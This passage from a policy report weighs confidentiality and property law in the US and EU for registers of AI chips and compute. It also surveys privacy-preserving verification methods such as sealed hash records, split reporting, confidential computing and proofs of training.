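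xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish general summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law. At a hearing on 18 November, the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosures, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

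### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation, and the Supreme Court held in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to sell pesticides, and objected when the agency could show the data to others or use them to assess competitors' products. The outcome depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

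- Before October 1972, the law promised no confidentiality, so Monsanto had no claim.
- From then until September 1978, the law promised to protect data marked as trade secrets, so breaking the promise could be a taking.
- After that, the law stated how the agency could use and disclose the data, and Monsanto had no claim if the agency kept to those terms.

A chip register should therefore state from the start who may see each entry and for what purpose. If officials promised to use the figures only for a study of the defence industry and later gave them to a competitor, the developer would have a strong claim. But stating the terms in advance may not be enough if they allow publication. Monsanto received permission to sell pesticides in return for its data, and a developer would get no comparable benefit for listing its chips. In 2015 the Court held that permission to sell raisins was not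 a special benefit that would excuse a taking. Keeping the entries confidential avoids most of this problem.

Companies also have to identify what is secret. The judge in xAI's case found that its property claim, as presented, was unlikely to succeed, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). PPC Land reports that xAI had described its secrets too generally. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty. But he thinks the law's application to older models could help xAI, because xAI released some of them before it knew it would have to disclose anything.

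Oregon's experience shows how much work secrecy claims can create. By May 2020, drug makers had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports. Their trade group put the total above 10,500 by December 2023, and the state had disclosed none of them. At half an hour per claim, reviewing 10,500 would take about 5,250 hours, or more than two and a half years of one person's work. A register could avoid disputes over each entry by making whole categories of information confidential, such as serial numbers and exact locations.

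Sokhansanj notes that California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, and that the state leaves such secrets out of its own public reports. He acknowledges that this can weaken transparency. If a developer removes too much, the public cannot judge its safety practices, so a regulator should be able to read the full version.

### Confidential filings and the risk of theft

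Federal law protects much of what companies file. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents, exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without authorization. If a company asks for confidentiality, the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the 2024 reporting proposal, bars officials from publishing the information unless the President finds that secrecy would harm national defence.

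Federal statistics have even stronger protection. An agency that collects information for statistical purposes under a promise of confidentiality cannot use it to punish the company that supplied it, and an employee who breaks the promise faces up to five years in prison. A census of chips on these terms would give companies little reason to lie, but it could not be used for enforcement. Officials who noticed a suspicious cluster in the census could not send an inspector there on that basis.

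Confidential information held by governments can be released by mistake or stolen even when the law protects it. When the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists in 2021, it noted that the state had accidentally posted almost 2,000 confidential filings online. In January 2024, hackers broke into the federal system that stored security plans and staff information for high-risk chemical facilities. The system still held these files six months after the chemical-facility program had lapsed. The agency running it found no evidence that the hackers had removed data but could not rule out that they had seen it.

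A full register of AI developers' holdings would be an attractive target. A foreign government could use it to estimate how fast American companies will advance, choose a data center to sabotage, or find out which laboratories keep pathogens. Some of this information is already public, since satellite images show the largest data centers. The most sensitive entries would be network layouts, security arrangements, storage rooms, and links between a developer and its outside laboratories.

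Officials could reduce the damage from a data theft by keeping less information in one place. The central office might hold each site's approximate capacity and a contact, while serial numbers and room plans stayed at the site for inspectors to read. Chip and pathogen records could be kept in separate systems and linked by a common company number when an investigation required it. Both systems should delete details that no longer serve a purpose. These measures would slow an emergency response a little, so the central office would still need to know whom to call and which laboratories can take instructions from a model.

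Theft is easier to guard against than misuse by officials authorized to search the register. An agency can log every search and have an inspector general review the log. The law can forbid officials to use entries for unrelated purposes, such as choosing contractors. De Mooy proposes annual statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. The agency could publish similar figures on inspections and emergency orders without revealing anything about a particular cluster.

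### European limits

The European Union has a wider set of written rights. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and communications, personal data, the freedom to run a business, and property, including intellectual property. A government can limit these rights only by law and only as far as necessary for a legitimate aim. Judges call this proportionality and ask whether a less intrusive measure would have worked.

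The EU's Court of Justice applied that test to registers in 2022, when it struck down a rule that gave the general public access to information about companies' beneficial owners. It held that the rule went further than necessary to fight money laundering. Authorities could still use the registers. A European register of AI chips would be easier to defend, since most entries would describe companies, but a public list of the individuals who own those companies would face the same objection.

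The EU's data-protection law covers information about identifiable people. A chip's serial number is not personal data by itself, but a log showing which employee started a training run is. An authority would need a legal basis to collect the log, should take no more than it needs, and would have to delete the data once it no longer needs it for that purpose. No general federal law of this kind protects American employees. In 2011 the Supreme Court upheld detailed background checks on contractors at a NASA laboratory, relying partly on safeguards against disclosure.

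In EU competition cases, the European Commission can order an inspection of a business without a judge's prior approval. If the company resists and national law requires a warrant, the national court checks that the order is genuine and that any force is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot question whether the inspection is needed. The company can challenge the order afterwards in the EU's own courts. In 2015 the Court of Justice accepted this arrangement in a case brought by the railway company Deutsche Bahn. However, it annulled two follow-up inspections because the Commission had told its inspectors, before the first inspection, about a suspicion outside that inspection's scope.

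This suggests that if a European body gained the power to inspect data centers, judges would not let inspectors sent to count chips go there hoping to find something else. Courts also limit demands for information. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's lengthy questions to cement companies because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely.

The AI Act gives the Commission no such right of entry, but it protects the information companies send. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary to assess risks and use their powers. They must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, secure the data and delete them once they are no longer needed. Requiring a company to report the compute used for one model fits these terms better than requiring a permanent list of all its chips. Legislators who wanted such a list would have to explain why a shorter one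 would be insufficient.

### Designs that reveal less

Overseers can often check a claim without seeing all the information behind it. The methods for doing this differ in what they hide. Some are ready to use, but others may never work at the scale of a frontier cluster.

| Design | What it hides | What it can still prove | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate figures | Each company's holdings | The total, if the reports are honest | In use for official statistics |
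| Sealed records | The contents until someone opens them | That nobody has changed the records since filing | The mathematics is ready; developers need common log formats |
| Independent auditors | Details from the government and the public | Whatever the auditor can check on site | Available |
| Power and network meters | Data and code | Energy use and traffic over time | Needs engineering work |
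| Confidential computing | Each party's data from the other | The result of an agreed test | Available, but open to physical attack |
| Cryptographic proofs of training | Weights and training data | That the developer followed stated steps | Research on small models |

Publishing only combined totals protects trade secrets poorly in an industry with few companies. If two developers hold nearly all the chips in a published total, each can subtract its own and estimate the other's. Delaying publication makes the figures less useful to competitors, but officials need them sooner, because a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could complete six training runs of 10²⁶ operations in six months.

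Providers can also let officials learn a total without revealing its parts. Suppose a developer rents 43 million chip-hours from one provider and 44 million from another. Each provider splits its figure into two random numbers that add up to it, then sends one to a government office and the other to an auditor.

| | Sent to the office | Sent to the auditor | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First provider | 90 | −47 | 43 |
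| Second provider | −20 | 64 | 44 |
| Total (millions) | 70 | 17 | 87 |

Neither the office nor the auditor can work out how much either provider supplied. When they combine their totals, they get 87 million, more than the roughly 69 million needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Employers in Boston have used a similar method to study pay gaps without showing anyone their payrolls. This method fails if the office and the auditor secretly share their numbers, or if the developer rents under two names that nobody has linked.

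A developer can seal a record using a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The developer keeps its job log and submits only the fingerprint. If an incident occurs, it hands over the log, and officials recalculate the fingerprint to check that nobody has changed the log. If an entry is short, the developer has to add a long random number before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, a thief who knew that the file held a chip count below one million could calculate the fingerprint of every possible count and find the match in about a second.

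The developer can also reveal a few records without opening the rest. It seals each of the month's 72 million chip-hour records with its own fingerprint, then combines the fingerprints in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one remains. After the developer has filed this final fingerprint, the inspector picks 300 chip-hours at random. For each, the developer supplies the record and up to 27 other fingerprints, enough to recalculate the final one. The supplied fingerprints are 32 bytes each and total about 260 kilobytes. The inspector sees 0.0004% of the month's records. The seal prevents later changes, but inspectors would still need other evidence, such as power readings, to catch a developer that entered false information before sealing.

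Independent auditors are the most flexible option, because a person can ask why a record looks odd. They can read sensitive files at the developer's office and send officials only their conclusions. But the developer must then trust the auditor with those files, and the auditor may work for several competitors and could be bribed or hacked. A developer's secrets are safer if auditors leave their notes on site and wait before taking a job at a rival.

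Meters on a cluster's power supply and network reveal less than an auditor could. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes versions that would detect tampering and report remotely, but could not show what the chips were computing. The meters would still record every change in a company's workload, so a competitor might learn from the readings when the company trains its models.

Confidential computing protects both sides in tests of dangerous capabilities. The developer supplies a model, and the government supplies questions about pathogens that it does not want to publish. Both sides review the software beforehand, the test runs inside a protected part of the chip, and both learn only the score. The board warns that this protection is unlikely to withstand every government that tries to break in. The developer may be able to break in even more easily, because it owns the machine. In October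 2025, academic researchers showed that an attacker with physical access could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors using equipment costing less than $1,000.

Cryptographic proofs would not depend on protected hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data used. The difficulty is the extra computation. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image model with ten million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, one step of a model with 100 billion parameters would take about 104 days on the same equipment, and a training run has many thousands of steps. More machines and better methods would shorten this, but Ansari still places proof of training among the least mature mechanisms.

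A check that takes less compute is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves its model at regular intervals, and a verifier reruns randomly chosen steps to see whether they lead from one saved version to the next. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 1,000 H100s for about 29 days. The verifier needs the weights and data for those steps, so the rerun would have to happen somewhere secure. The UN board suggests neutral data centers that the parties build and guard together. Companies inside one country could use a simpler version, with the developer and the auditor each holding a key to the room.

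DNA screening already uses cryptography of this kind. SecureDNA, a non-profit foundation, lets suppliers check orders in encrypted form, so it does not learn what a customer is making and the supplier does not obtain the list of dangerous sequences. Screening orders this way is easier than proving how someone trained a model, because the software only has to look for matches. Customers still give up some privacy when an order matches, because a match can lead to questions about who placed the order.

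### Whether better designs settle the conflict

Egan and Heim argue that controlling remote access to chips "does not require privacy trade-offs to be effective", because cloud providers already know how much computing power each customer uses. This is convincing if a provider only compares its own billing records with a threshold, but less so once the government receives those records, since officials can combine them with tax, customs and security files that no provider has. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would also ask customers about their owners and purposes, which a provider may not otherwise need to know.

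Others hope that future hardware will allow monitoring without exposing confidential information. The UN board describes designs that could attest to any property of a computation without revealing the rest. The most optimistic experts estimate that production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. The optimists may be right, and a domestic overseer does not need protection as strong as rival governments would. But the board also recognises that reporting even location or capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information, and encryption cannot hide a fact that the overseer needs to know.

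Undeclared clusters are a harder problem. A cryptographic proof can show that a declared cluster did what its owner claims, but not that the owner has no other cluster. To find an undeclared one, officials need outside evidence, employees willing to talk, or a right to enter buildings. Suppose 200 industrial sites use enough power to hide a large cluster, and one of them is hiding one. Asking every site to explain its power use would trouble 199 innocent owners, however good the proofs from declared data centers were.

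Officials can reduce that burden by starting with the least intrusive evidence. They might compare the 200 sites' power use with public permits, ask questions only where the two differ, and seek a warrant only if the answers make no sense. If they had to question ten owners and enter one site, they would not need to contact the other 190 owners. However, they would be more likely to miss a cluster whose owner had obtained a convincing permit. This approach works less well for pathogens, because an undeclared freezer would not stand out in a site's power use.
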